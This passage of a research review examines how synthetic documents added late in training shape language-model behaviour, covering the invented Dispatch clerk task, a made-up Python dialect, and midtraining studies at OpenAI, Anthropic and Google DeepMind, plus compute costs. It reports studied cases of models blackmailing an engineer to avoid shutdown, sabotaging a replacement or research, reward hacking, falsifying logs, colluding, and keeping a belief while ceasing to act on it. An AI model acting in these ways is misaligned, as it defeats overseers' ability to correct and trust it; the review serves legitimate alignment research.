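The amount of synthetic text ranged from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. These totals include four passes over the same documents, so the 190-million-token condition used 47.5 million distinct tokens, or about 47,600 documents. Control models were trained on the same total amount of text, all of it replay data.

In the job, called Dispatch, the model is a clerk who assigns crews to voyages in an invented sea-trading world. One set of documents describes AI clerks who follow a charter, and another describes AI clerks who maximise profit. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if its skill rating is at least the voyage's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs this week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs this year. The clerk breaks ties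 by the most days since the last job, then the most deferrals this quarter, then the lowest registry rank. The charter has no rule about price. The payment for a voyage is fixed, so a clerk who wants profit picks the cheapest crew.

One training example is a five-day voyage for three sailors, with a difficulty of 4. Five crews bid, but only Kest, with a skill rating of 5, is skilled enough, so the charter requires Kest. Kest charges 40 coins to mobilise, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty, for a total of 40 + 20 × 15 + 65 = 405 coins. The next cheapest crew, Uvara, charges 510. A clerk would choose Kest whether the motive was to follow the charter or to minimise cost, so a model can learn the job from this example without learning which motive the clerk has.

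Now suppose Kest's daily rate were 35 coins. Its bill would be 40 + 35 × 15 + 65 = 630. The charter would still require Kest, but a clerk who wanted profit would send Uvara and save 120 coins. The researchers tested the models on conflicts like this one, in which the charter's choice cost, on average, about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

### What 164 contrary examples did

When all 8,192 task examples were ambiguous, the documents determined how the models behaved. GLM-4.5-Air trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents picked the charter's crew in 90% of conflicts. When trained on the same amount of text about profit, it picked the cheapest crew in 92%. The control picked the charter's crew in 37% and the cheapest in 55%.

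The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with conflicts in which the clerk acted against the motive in the model's documents. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. The table shows how often models picked the charter's crew, with and without the 164 profit-seeking examples.

| Model and synthetic tokens | Documents | Ambiguous examples only (%) | With 164 profit-seeking examples (%) |
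|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million | Charter | 65 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | None (control) | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million | Charter | 75 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None (control) | 43 | 10 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million | Charter | 90 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | None (control) | 37 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 1 billion | Charter | 89 | 17 |

Using five times as many charter documents raised GLM's score after the contrary examples by only 4 points. The choices of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model barely changed at any dose.

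The result is less lopsided than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives. Picking the cheapest crew is correct in all 8,192 examples, while following the charter is correct in only 8,028, so a model that learned one rule to fit every example would learn to choose on price. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the benefit of midtraining also disappeared in another experiment, where 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous.

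The profit motive was harder to train away. After 164 examples favouring the charter, the model trained on profit documents still picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the control. This is the only clear case of resistance the researchers found, and it comes from a single run.

In conversation, the 90% model and the 13% model were almost indistinguishable. They answered questions about the charter's rules about equally well, recited the rules about as readily when asked how they would choose a crew, and were about as likely to state a preference for following rules over making money. So a model can keep an implanted belief but stop acting on it, and tests of belief depth that rely mainly on questions would not detect the change.

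With ambiguous examples only, the charter models kept choosing the charter's crew as its price rose. After the contrary examples, they chose it less and less often as the price rose. Putting the full rules in the prompt helped a Gemma 27B model, but reminding it that it was a dispatcher or telling it to follow the charter by name did not noticeably help.

### Rules that the task examples never showed

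A developer can't demonstrate every behaviour it wants, and one hope is that midtraining will fill the gaps. To test this, the researchers designed task examples that all favoured the charter, but in which two of its seven rules, the weekly limit on runs and the tie-break on deferrals, never decided the answer. The models had seen both rules in the midtraining documents.

On the five demonstrated rules, the control and charter models both scored almost perfectly, so the examples alone were enough to teach those rules. On the other two rules, the charter documents raised GLM's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma 27B's from 26% to 37%.

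Nearly every condition had only one training run. The researchers repeated the task fine-tuning several times for some 12-billion-parameter models, but that doesn't show how much results would vary between midtraining runs. Four Gemma 27B controls give a rough idea of this variation. They differed only in how much replay text they had seen, and after ambiguous fine-tuning they picked the charter's crew between 26% and 43% of the time. An 11-point gain on undemonstrated rules could therefore be mostly chance. GLM's 34-point gain is harder to attribute to chance, and the drop from 90% to 13% is far too large to be this kind of noise.

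Half of the documents worked through a case to a decision, and the other half described the practice in general terms. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated rules with the same amount of description, the gains shrank. They report reductions "by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma 27B, which could mean either the share lost or the share kept. A separate experiment on Gemma 12B is easier to interpret. Charter-following after ambiguous fine-tuning was 65% with the usual documents, 37% without worked cases for any rule, and 22% for the control, so about two thirds of the gain depended on the worked cases, which resembled the test.

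This affects how a researcher should imitate a changed corpus, D′. If D′ would mostly have contained essays and news articles about AI, synthetic documents that work through many decisions will probably make the model follow the described behaviour more reliably than the real text would have.

### Python 4

Baines and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on an invented version of Python in which every line ends with two semicolons and list indices start at one. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air again, along with Gemma 4 models with 12 and 31 billion parameters. The task examples used four of the new rules. Four others, including writing AND in capitals and multiplying nested lists with the @ sign, appeared only in the midtraining documents.

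Before task fine-tuning, the GLM model trained on 200 million tokens of these documents used the four undemonstrated rules in 75% of the problems designed to need them. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples showing the other rules, it used the four in 50%. The Gemma models fell further, from 60% to 24% at 31 billion parameters and from 48% to 9% at 12 billion. This failure differs from the one in Dispatch because the fine-tuning examples omitted the four rules but did not contradict them.

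The amount of midtraining mattered more here. Cutting it from 200 million tokens to 40 million reduced GLM's use of the undemonstrated rules from 41% to 11%. More midtraining on the same documents can therefore make an effect last longer, even though it gave little protection against contrary examples.

The researchers nearly missed the decline because the models became better at solving programming problems overall, including problems whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules. Almost all of the models' solutions turned out to be workarounds, such as multiplying two tables of numbers with nested loops.

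### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning required a model that could already reason, so the researchers midtrained the base version of Gemma 4 26B-A4B and added the resulting weight changes to Google's post-trained version. They then trained this model on the ambiguous Dispatch cases, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The charter documents had less effect under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. In the paper's main text, the gain in charter-following over the control is 34% after supervised fine-tuning and 8% after reinforcement learning without reasoning. The full results table gives a smaller gap for supervised fine-tuning, 40% against 20%, but the direction is the same. With reasoning, the charter model started with a moderate lead over the control, and this lead shrank slightly during training.

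The written reasoning shows that the model remembered at least some of the documents. It often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned in midtraining, and then picked the cheapest one anyway. The researchers don't know whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

This is weaker evidence than the supervised results. The charter model was trained on 190 million tokens of documents, while the control was trained on only 50 million tokens of ordinary text. The reward also came from ambiguous cases, so choosing on price was always rewarded. If price was easier for a model to compute than seven rules, the reward would not have pushed it to change its method.

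### Model spec midtraining again

The researchers also retested two results from Li and colleagues' work on model spec midtraining. The first was the cheese experiment, in which documents about affordability or American culture changed what models learned from the same conversations. Li and colleagues claim that the documents shape how later fine-tuning generalises, which is more than making the model somewhat keener on America directly. If T is the strength of the trait, the claim requires that

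T(documents, fine-tuning) − T(no documents, fine-tuning) − T(documents, no fine-tuning) + T(no documents, no fine-tuning) > 0.

A positive result means the documents have a larger effect when the fine-tuning follows them than when it doesn't. Across six models and two traits, the researchers found six clearly positive results, one marginal result and five that they couldn't distinguish from zero. The Llama model had the largest effect of any model for America (0.16) but none for affordability (−0.04). The effect seems real but unreliable in models of this size.

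The other retest used the email agent that can sabotage its own replacement. Qwen2.5-32B trained on the documents, with no contrary data, behaved harmfully in 6% of cases, close to the original result. When contrary examples made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, the rate rose to 31%. Without the documents, the same change raised the rate from 44% to 65%. At 20% contrary data, the model trained on the documents reached 67%, the same rate as the original assistant. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only at 80% contrary data.

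Here the documents kept a large advantage at the dose of contrary data that wiped out almost all of it in Dispatch, probably because the other 98% of the examples demonstrated the desired behaviour. The documents gave the model a better starting point but did not make it less sensitive to contrary data, which raised harmful behaviour by 25 points with the documents and 21 without. Li and colleagues' own test had suggested more resistance, but harmful behaviour in that test was already about 50% with no contrary data. This doesn't match their headline figure of 5%, and it left little room for a rise.

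### The same documents before, after or beside post-training

Baines and colleagues compared three ways of adding 16 million tokens of Dispatch documents to Gemma 3 12B's training. The first trained the model on the documents before instruction fine-tuning. The second trained it on them after 90% of instruction fine-tuning, then completed the remaining 10%. The third, grafting, took the weight change from training on the documents and added it to a separately fine-tuned copy. The researchers plot the results without drawing a conclusion, but say that grafting "worked well as a proxy" for midtraining in early experiments. They recommend training a public assistant directly on the documents only as a quick check that a model can learn the task.

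Nutter and colleagues tested the two shortcuts in much more detail. They trained four of AuditBench's hidden behaviours into Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B, either by training the finished assistant directly or by training the base model and then grafting. They also measured the gap between the probabilities each model assigned to the existence of real things and of made-up ones. This gap was 87 percentage points for the original Qwen assistant and 78 for the original Llama. Direct training cut it to 31 and 23 points, while grafting left it at 70 and 66. Qwen3-14B originally assigned a 1% probability to Harry Potter being real, which rose to 55% after direct training and 25% after grafting.

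The grafts also showed the behaviours less strongly, particularly on Llama, where the average score was 27 for the original, 75 after direct training and 42 for the graft. They may therefore have been less damaged only because they had changed less. To check this, the researchers implanted false facts in Qwen3-14B and stopped the direct training as soon as the model's belief in them matched the graft's. The directly trained model still had much less consistent preferences (33 on a 100-point scale, against 60 for the graft and 65 for the original) and lower capability (66 against 78). So the timing of the documents causes some of the damage, even when belief is equally strong.

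The document tag that Slocum and colleagues use also helps. On Qwen3-14B, it lowered the directly trained models' belief in made-up things from 59% to 28%, but also weakened the behaviour by about 13 points.

Grafting works less well for training on conversations. After direct fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice, 15% to 17% of Qwen3-14B's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Grafts of the same training had almost no effect until the researchers multiplied the weight change by 2.5 or 3, which raised the rates to between 12% and 16%. The need for this adjustment is another reason not to use grafting to measure the size of an effect.

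### Whether pretraining would have made the charter last

Brittleness is a problem for a developer whatever its cause, but it counts against the substitute only if spreading the same documents through pretraining would have produced a more durable effect. If M′ would also have dropped to about 13% after 164 contrary examples, then M*, the late-trained model, accurately reproduced the weak effect of pretraining on those documents.

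Some evidence suggests that M′ would have done better. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* reports an experiment in which models with 135 million parameters were exposed to different amounts of a music dataset during pretraining, then were trained on it until they stopped improving. At that point they were about equally good at predicting music, but after further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models exposed to more of the music during pretraining had forgotten less of it. Comparing M* and M′ immediately after post-training could miss a difference like this.

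The paper explains the result with a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and never learns the weakest. Suppose the specialised data contain a pattern of strength β that is absent from ordinary text. If these data make up a share α of pretraining, the pattern has an effective strength of αβ, and the network learns it if this exceeds a threshold. A network that missed the pattern in pretraining cannot learn it later, because in this model a feature that starts at zero stays there. It has to fit the specialised data by changing features it also uses for other things. The next round of fine-tuning reverses those changes, but does not affect features that the new fine-tuning data never activate.

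Real models are less rigid than this, since GLM clearly learned new rules in midtraining. But the Python 4 results look like the kind of forgetting the theory describes. The models lost the four missing rules even though the task examples never used them. If M′ had stored those rules in dedicated features, the same fine-tuning might have left them intact.

The theory gives much less reason to expect M′ to resist contrary examples in Dispatch. It predicts protection only when later training leaves the specialised features alone, and the 164 examples were about the same choice the charter governs. A simple calculation suggests that a prior commitment would have to be very strong to survive them. Suppose a clerk who wants profit and a clerk who follows the charter each act on their motive 90% of the time when the two motives conflict. The first is then nine times as likely as the second to produce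 each profit-seeking example. Even if the odds start at a million to one for the charter, they favour profit after seven examples. Gradient descent doesn't update odds like this, but it is hard to see how spreading the documents through pretraining would produce a commitment that survived 164.

The controls' preferences in Dispatch came from ordinary pretraining rather than late documents, and they changed just as easily. In GLM, 164 examples lowered the control's charter-following from 37% to 5%, or raised it to 77% when the examples favoured the charter. These preferences were weak to begin with, so the results don't show what would happen to a strong one.

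The experiments on documents about AI don't settle the matter because none of them used later training that directly contradicted the documents. Tice and colleagues' late models lost more of their advantage in post-training than the early one did. Sam and colleagues' results after further fine-tuning depended on the decoding method. An early draft by Tice and colleagues reported that harmless fine-tuning moved assistants back towards the misalignment rates they had before post-training, but in the later version the assistants' rates hardly changed.

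The collapse in Dispatch is probably weak evidence against late training as a substitute, because M′ would probably have collapsed too. The fading of undemonstrated rules is more worrying, because early exposure seems most likely to help there. A researcher who finds no effect in M* after post-training should therefore check whether the post-training data contain examples that bear on the trait. If they do, post-training the same model without those examples would show whether the documents had any effect to begin with. If the data contain no such examples, M′ might still have shown an effect that M* lost.

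A direct test would be to pretrain an early and a late model, as in the small-model comparisons, and give both the same post-training, with and without contrary examples. A reader of Tice and colleagues' post asked for the late half of this comparison, with the same documents and further fine-tuning afterwards, and the researchers replied that they hoped to look at it. Using Dispatch for this test would take a lot of compute. It had no clear effect on a 4-billion-parameter model, so the two models might need around 12 billion parameters each, unless someone designs a simpler job that smaller models can learn.

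## Midtraining experiments inside AI companies

Independent groups usually follow midtraining with a round or two of fine-tuning, while AI companies can use much longer post-training, including extensive reinforcement learning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published midtraining experiments in 2026. None of them pretrained M′, the model with the changed corpus, so their results are mainly useful for judging how far the effects of late documents spread and how well they last.

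### Tice and colleagues' documents in a larger reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used documents published by Tice and colleagues. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI system takes the aligned action, and another on the same number in which it takes the misaligned action. They added no replay data. The baseline had no midtraining.

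All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effects. Afterwards, the models did about equally well on difficult science questions and programming contests.

As expected, the model trained on aligned documents did best on the two-choice questions that came with the documents, followed by the baseline and then the model trained on misaligned documents. The gaps were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter assistants, where documents added in midtraining moved the score by about 10 points in either direction. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which have no matching documents.

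According to OpenAI's introduction, these effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeats this claim. But the detailed results still show a clear gap on these questions, so the introduction seems to overstate how much the effects faded.

The gap mostly closed on tests less like the documents. The researchers ran seven chat tests, including one for deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations and one for removing safety checks. The model trained on aligned documents and the model trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five of them. The aligned-document model did better on a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned-document model did better on a benchmark of hard decisions affecting people's well-being. Both matched or beat the baseline on all seven.

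The agentic tests covered secret rule-breaking and programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests of colluding with other AI agents and falsifying logs, but worst on one that involved checking a long document.

### The salience explanation

Surprisingly, stories about misbehaving AI improved a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment failures more salient to the model. A story can teach the model about oversight and deception whether the AI in it hides a security flaw or reports it. Reinforcement learning might then need fewer examples to teach the model to behave well. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* gives a similar account of toxic text.

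However, this reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, not honesty or restraint. Scores on every chat test except blackmail still improved during it, but it isn't clear why, or why salience would help. The researchers also raise the possibility that the documents made the models better at recognising when they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour may not carry over to other situations.

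The experiment also lacks a control trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated text, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that even documents about an AI talking about baking reduced misalignment in a 120-billion-parameter model. Two more models would help, one trained on unrelated text and one on documents that describe the same dilemmas without revealing what the AI does. If the model trained on the dilemmas matched the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents, and the model trained on unrelated text didn't, salience would be a much better explanation.

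One of the dataset's creators replied that the results were more encouraging than OpenAI had made them sound. The differences on the two-choice questions had lasted through heavy reinforcement learning, and both kinds of documents had helped on some of the agentic tests closest to their subject. The team had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and the creator was confident that more work could greatly improve the agentic results. But the creator agreed that most of the effect probably came from salience and not from teaching the model what kind of character to be.

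The reply is right that the effect on the questions lasted. The chat results support training on aligned documents less strongly, because misaligned documents usually helped as much.

In Tice and colleagues' small models, misaligned documents made the finished assistant worse when added late and better when included throughout. OpenAI's results complicate this pattern. When OpenAI added such documents late, it got worse results on the two-choice questions but equal or better results in chat. Whether late documents help or harm can therefore depend on the test, and a researcher who used only one kind of test could easily draw the wrong conclusion about M′.

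### Constitutional documents and stories at Anthropic

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers concluded that in unfamiliar agentic situations, the models relied on what they had learned about AI systems in pretraining, including from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

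If the explanation is correct, changing what a base model expects of AI systems should change its behaviour. The researchers tested this on the base models of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were pretrained before the blackmail scenario was published. They trained the models on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, then fine-tuned them on a small, general set of conversations. Although the stories didn't target the test scenarios, the models misbehaved significantly less often than those that hadn't been trained on the stories.

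A larger set added documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, some of which were neutral or critical. The best mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling when the text reached 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories in which an AI shows good psychological habits, such as staying calm in a difficult conversation, lowered misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

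The researchers also turned each set of documents into conversations in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. The difference was small on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suspect that models normally learn facts from documents, whereas training on conversations about unfamiliar facts may also teach them that the assistant makes things up.

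Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. This is some evidence that they did more than memorise it, though training on more documents could improve both recall and behaviour without one causing the other. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. This difference remained even in the finished Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn a great deal about a character without fully treating it as itself.

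Anthropic also tried a more efficient method than training on documents. It trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises users facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the model's average misalignment on three scenarios from 22% to about 1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the drop from 65% to 19%, which covers only blackmail and comes from a model with much lighter post-training.

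### What survived reinforcement learning at Anthropic

To see whether the improvement lasted, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model the size of Claude Haiku:

- one fine-tuned on general conversations and agentic tasks;
- one trained on the constitutional documents, then on the same general data;
- one trained on the documents, then on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour;
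- one trained on the documents, then on questions and answers about its values.

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the versions that started out more aligned stayed ahead throughout this training on the agentic scenarios, on questions about the constitution and on a broader automated assessment, which also measured admirable behaviour.

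Only a comparison of the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, since the other two also had different fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning also rewarded behaviour much like that in the documents, so the experiment shows that the documents can complement safety training, but not that their effects would survive a long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

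Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is weak evidence about the documents' effect, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios and made many other changes to the safety training of later models.

### Documents and conversations at Google DeepMind

An informal update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers wrote a short list of good traits and generated two kinds of training data from it. The first kind was documents, such as forum threads, emails and research papers, that described Gemini as having the traits. The second was conversations in which the assistant acted on the traits in reply to a single message. The researchers could use either kind alone or train on the documents and then on the conversations.

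They then tested the models in four situations unlike the conversations they had trained on:

- as a therapist, talking to a simulated client whose delusions keep growing;
- as an agent under pressure to break rules in order to meet a performance target;
- as an agent whose goals or autonomy are under threat;
- in a five-turn conversation with an AI auditor that tries to make the model act against a given trait.

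The conversations improved results on all four tests, though in some cases only mildly. The documents improved results on most of the tests, and combining them with the conversations often gave a further gain. The best models kept most of their general capability. The team describes no reinforcement learning after these stages, so the results can't show how long the improvements would last.

The documents were much better at teaching the models to state the traits. When asked for important values or principles, models trained on documents gave answers closer to the list than models trained only on conversations did. But the document-trained models often failed to act on the traits they could recite. Anthropic's results fit this pattern, because the clearest advantage of documents over conversations was on recall.

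The team also spent many weeks on midtraining without a good result and often saw severe losses of capability. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a finished assistant seemed to help. It also made the agentic tests easier to interpret, because a model that has lost the ability to use its tools may generate a made-up reason for not using them, which looks like a principled refusal.

Some problems came from patterns across the training data that looked harmless in any single example. In an early attempt to teach Gemini when to ask for clarification, every conversation was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?" Many of the documents had a character who criticised Gemini and then realised that it had been right. The team built a tool that uses a language model to find and count such patterns, so that researchers can remove them before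 training.

The team thinks a model will learn to show a trait everywhere if it sees too many examples of it in suitable situations. This is a particular risk for M*, which trains on the documents in a concentrated block.

### Why the companies' results differ

The amount of text doesn't explain why Anthropic's documents seemed to work better than OpenAI's. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens. Anthropic's largest sets had 300 to 350 million, and it saw an effect with only 14 million. OpenAI suggests that 340 million may not have been enough, which could be true for those documents in that model, but the total is not unusually small.

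The stage of training at which the documents were added doesn't explain it either, since both companies trained a base model before post-training. It may explain some of Google DeepMind's early failures, which occurred when the company added documents to a model that was already an assistant.

The content of the documents is a more likely reason. Tice and colleagues' documents mostly describe an AI facing a particular choice and what it does. Anthropic's documents explain the principles behind Claude's behaviour and discuss them from several points of view, and some are stories that narrate an AI's reasoning. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that training on documents was more effective when they explained the values behind rules. Anthropic also had Claude rewrite each document and filter out those that did not fit the constitution.

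Post-training probably matters at least as much. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its models on mathematics, code and reasoning, while Anthropic rewarded its models for being harmless. Baines and colleagues' experiment with an invented dispatch job also suggests that post-training matters, since the documents had less effect when reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning. But neither company tried the other's post-training, so nobody knows whether the effect of Anthropic's documents would have lasted through OpenAI's.

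Post-training can also instil good behaviour without any documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) improved results on dozens of alignment benchmarks by rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Such training could hide any difference between M* and M′.

The disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI also looks smaller when their tests are similar. Anthropic's most striking result is for blackmail, and OpenAI used a lightly adapted version of the same scenario. In that test, OpenAI's model trained on aligned documents did better than both the model trained on misaligned documents and the baseline. Most of OpenAI's null results come from tests of other behaviour, such as cheating on impossible programming tasks, for which Anthropic reports no comparable experiment with documents.

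Anthropic did not publish a version of its main experiment that used documents about badly behaved AI. If salience explains most of OpenAI's gains in chat, it could also explain some of the fall in blackmail that Anthropic found. The best evidence against salience as a full explanation comes from an earlier Anthropic experiment. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing Claude's tendency to reward hack could either increase or decrease its reward hacking. If only the subject's salience mattered, the documents should not have moved the behaviour in opposite directions.

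### Using these results for open-weight models

An outside researcher who trains a large open-weight base model on added documents and then fine-tunes it on ordinary conversations has a model much like Anthropic's before reinforcement learning. The documents could plausibly have a strong effect at that point, and Anthropic's results suggest that further safety training needn't remove it. OpenAI's results suggest that a long run of reasoning training could leave little of the effect except on questions close to the documents. The effect measured after light fine-tuning may therefore differ from the effect in a finished product.

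Constitutional training holds up even less well when later training rewards the opposite behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on the open-weight assistant gpt-oss-20b. They used documents, conversations and reinforcement learning to teach it a short constitution, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The constitutional training slowed this learning, but by the end the model gave harmful answers nearly as often as one without it. Leaving out the rule against causing harm made little difference to the slowdown, so that rule can't have been the main reason for it.

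Khursheed and colleagues also found that the reasoning of the model with the constitution usually included an argument that its rules didn't cover the request, while the other model's reasoning often included no justification. The final rate of harmful answers would not have shown this difference, so a comparison of M* with M′ should include the models' reasoning where possible.

The percentages the companies report don't carry over to open-weight models. The companies don't disclose their models' sizes, and outsiders can't examine the original corpora. An open-weight model with different pretraining could respond more strongly to the same training, or hardly at all.

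The designs are easier to reuse. OpenAI included both aligned and misaligned documents, which is especially valuable because with the aligned set alone, its chat results would have looked like evidence that good examples make a model better behaved. A study of a changed corpus should include documents with the opposite message. It should also test behaviour in settings that vary in how closely they resemble the documents, and check that a model which declines to act can still use its tools.

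The documents in OpenAI's experiment are public, so an outside group could repeat it on an open-weight base model. The group could then train one copy of the midtrained model with reinforcement learning for reasoning and another with reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which would help show how much of the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results comes from post-training. Applying both kinds of reinforcement learning to the models that Tice and colleagues pretrained on the same kinds of documents would provide the comparison with M′ that all three companies' experiments lack.

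## Compute and money: the substitute against the full run

Late training is attractive mainly because it is cheap. A midtraining run on the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model costs about $3,000 at current rental prices, while pretraining the model again would cost around $7 million. But a single late run provides little evidence of how closely the result matches pretraining from scratch. A study with enough controls and repeats to be credible costs about sixty times as much as one run, and pretraining even small models for comparison can cost more than all the late training of the large one.

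### Estimating compute from parameters and tokens

The usual estimate of the compute for a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where N is the number of parameters used for each token, T is the number of tokens, and C counts individual additions and multiplications. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to change the weights takes about four more. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) traces the formula to OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws. For a mixture of experts, N is the number of active parameters.

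The formula leaves out some of the computation, so it is good enough for short documents but not for long agentic tasks. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) adds terms for the router and for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others and takes more operations per token as the text gets longer. In benchmarks from NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an H100 GPU training Qwen3-235B on sequences of 4,096 tokens performed 320 trillion operations a second (320 teraflops), of which the formula accounts for 281 trillion. On newer chips, with sequences of 131,072 tokens, each token took 5.6 times as many operations as the formula predicts.

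A bigger problem is that the formula gives the number of operations but not how long they take. In a mixture of experts, GPUs have to send tokens to experts stored on other GPUs. NVIDIA says this communication can take up to 60% of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3 if it isn't optimised. The experts also do many small calculations, which use the chips inefficiently. Two groups can therefore pay very different amounts to train the same model on the same text.

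Unless stated otherwise, dollar figures here assume $4.50 per GPU-hour, the on-demand H100 price in Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*. Nebius charged $3.85 until October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026) puts market rents nearer $3 in August, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives $2.35 for one-year contracts in March. These prices go out of date quickly. Rents for the newer H200 have risen 160% this year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

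### A small model from start to finish

Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. The formula gives 2.3 × 10²² operations, which would take about 14,000 GPU-hours at the 449 teraflops per GPU they reached. A full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. That figure includes post-training, which accounts for little of the difference. The rest is presumably attention computation, interruptions and other overhead.

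The researchers assumed $1.75 per GPU-hour, or $35,000 per model. At $4.50, the same model costs $90,000.

If GPU-hours scale with tokens, repeating the 50-billion-token midtraining stage would take about 1,800 GPU-hours ($8,200), and the final continuation on 1 billion tokens would take about 36 GPU-hours ($160). Supervised fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens would take about 145 GPU-hours, and preference training took five hours on six newer GPUs. These two post-training stages therefore cost several times as much as the continuation. The continuation and post-training together cost only about 1% as much as a new model.

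### Nemotron 3 Super

Nemotron 3 Super has 12 billion active parameters, and pretraining it on 25 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. O'Brien and colleagues then trained it on 600 million tokens of midtraining data and 258 million tokens of conversations. This additional training took about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, 29,000 times fewer than pretraining.

At the 320 teraflops of NVIDIA's H100 benchmark, their run would have taken 54 GPU-hours. It took about 690 on GH200 chips, whose GPUs are similar to an H100. They therefore achieved 25 teraflops, and using the formula with the published benchmark would have underestimated the bill by a factor of 13.

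Several things could explain the gap. The researchers split the model across 64 GPUs in 16 machines, so a lot of data had to move between machines. The run lasted only about eleven hours, and loading and saving a model of this size may have taken up much of that time. Spending weeks tuning the software for a $3,100 run also makes little sense. For planning, a measured cost from a similar group is much more useful than a chip maker's benchmark.

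A full pretraining run would be large enough to justify the tuning. At 320 teraflops per GPU, it would take 1.56 million H100-hours, or $7.0 million. NVIDIA's own run probably needed fewer GPU-hours, because *Nemotron 3 Super* describes pretraining most of the network in a fast four-bit number format. The late run, as it actually went, was about 2,300 times cheaper than a well-tuned full run would be. That is far less than 29,000 times, but it still reduces the cost from a company's budget to a small grant.

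### Restarting partway through

A researcher could also go back to an earlier checkpoint, where the learning rate is still high, and repeat the rest of pretraining. For Trinity Large, Arcee AI released a checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens into a 17-trillion-token run, so the researcher would still have to train on 41% of the run's tokens.

The full run used 2,048 NVIDIA B300 GPUs for 33 days, or 1.62 million GPU-hours. Repeating the last 7 trillion tokens would take about 670,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $6.3 million at Nebius's on-demand price of $9.50 per GPU-hour. Arcee says it spent $20 million in total on Trinity Large and three other models, including salaries and data.

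Annealing the checkpoint on much less text is more realistic. Two branches of 100 billion tokens each, one with the added documents and one without, would cost about $180,000 at Arcee's training speed.

Olmo 3 32B's intermediate checkpoints make it possible to add documents partway through pretraining and then complete the run. Starting from the halfway point means training on 2.75 trillion tokens, which would take about 330,000 H100-hours, or $1.5 million, at the speed Tice and colleagues reached. Repeating only the last 5% of pretraining would cost about $150,000, but it would test a much smaller difference in when the documents are added.

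### Memory and the number of GPUs

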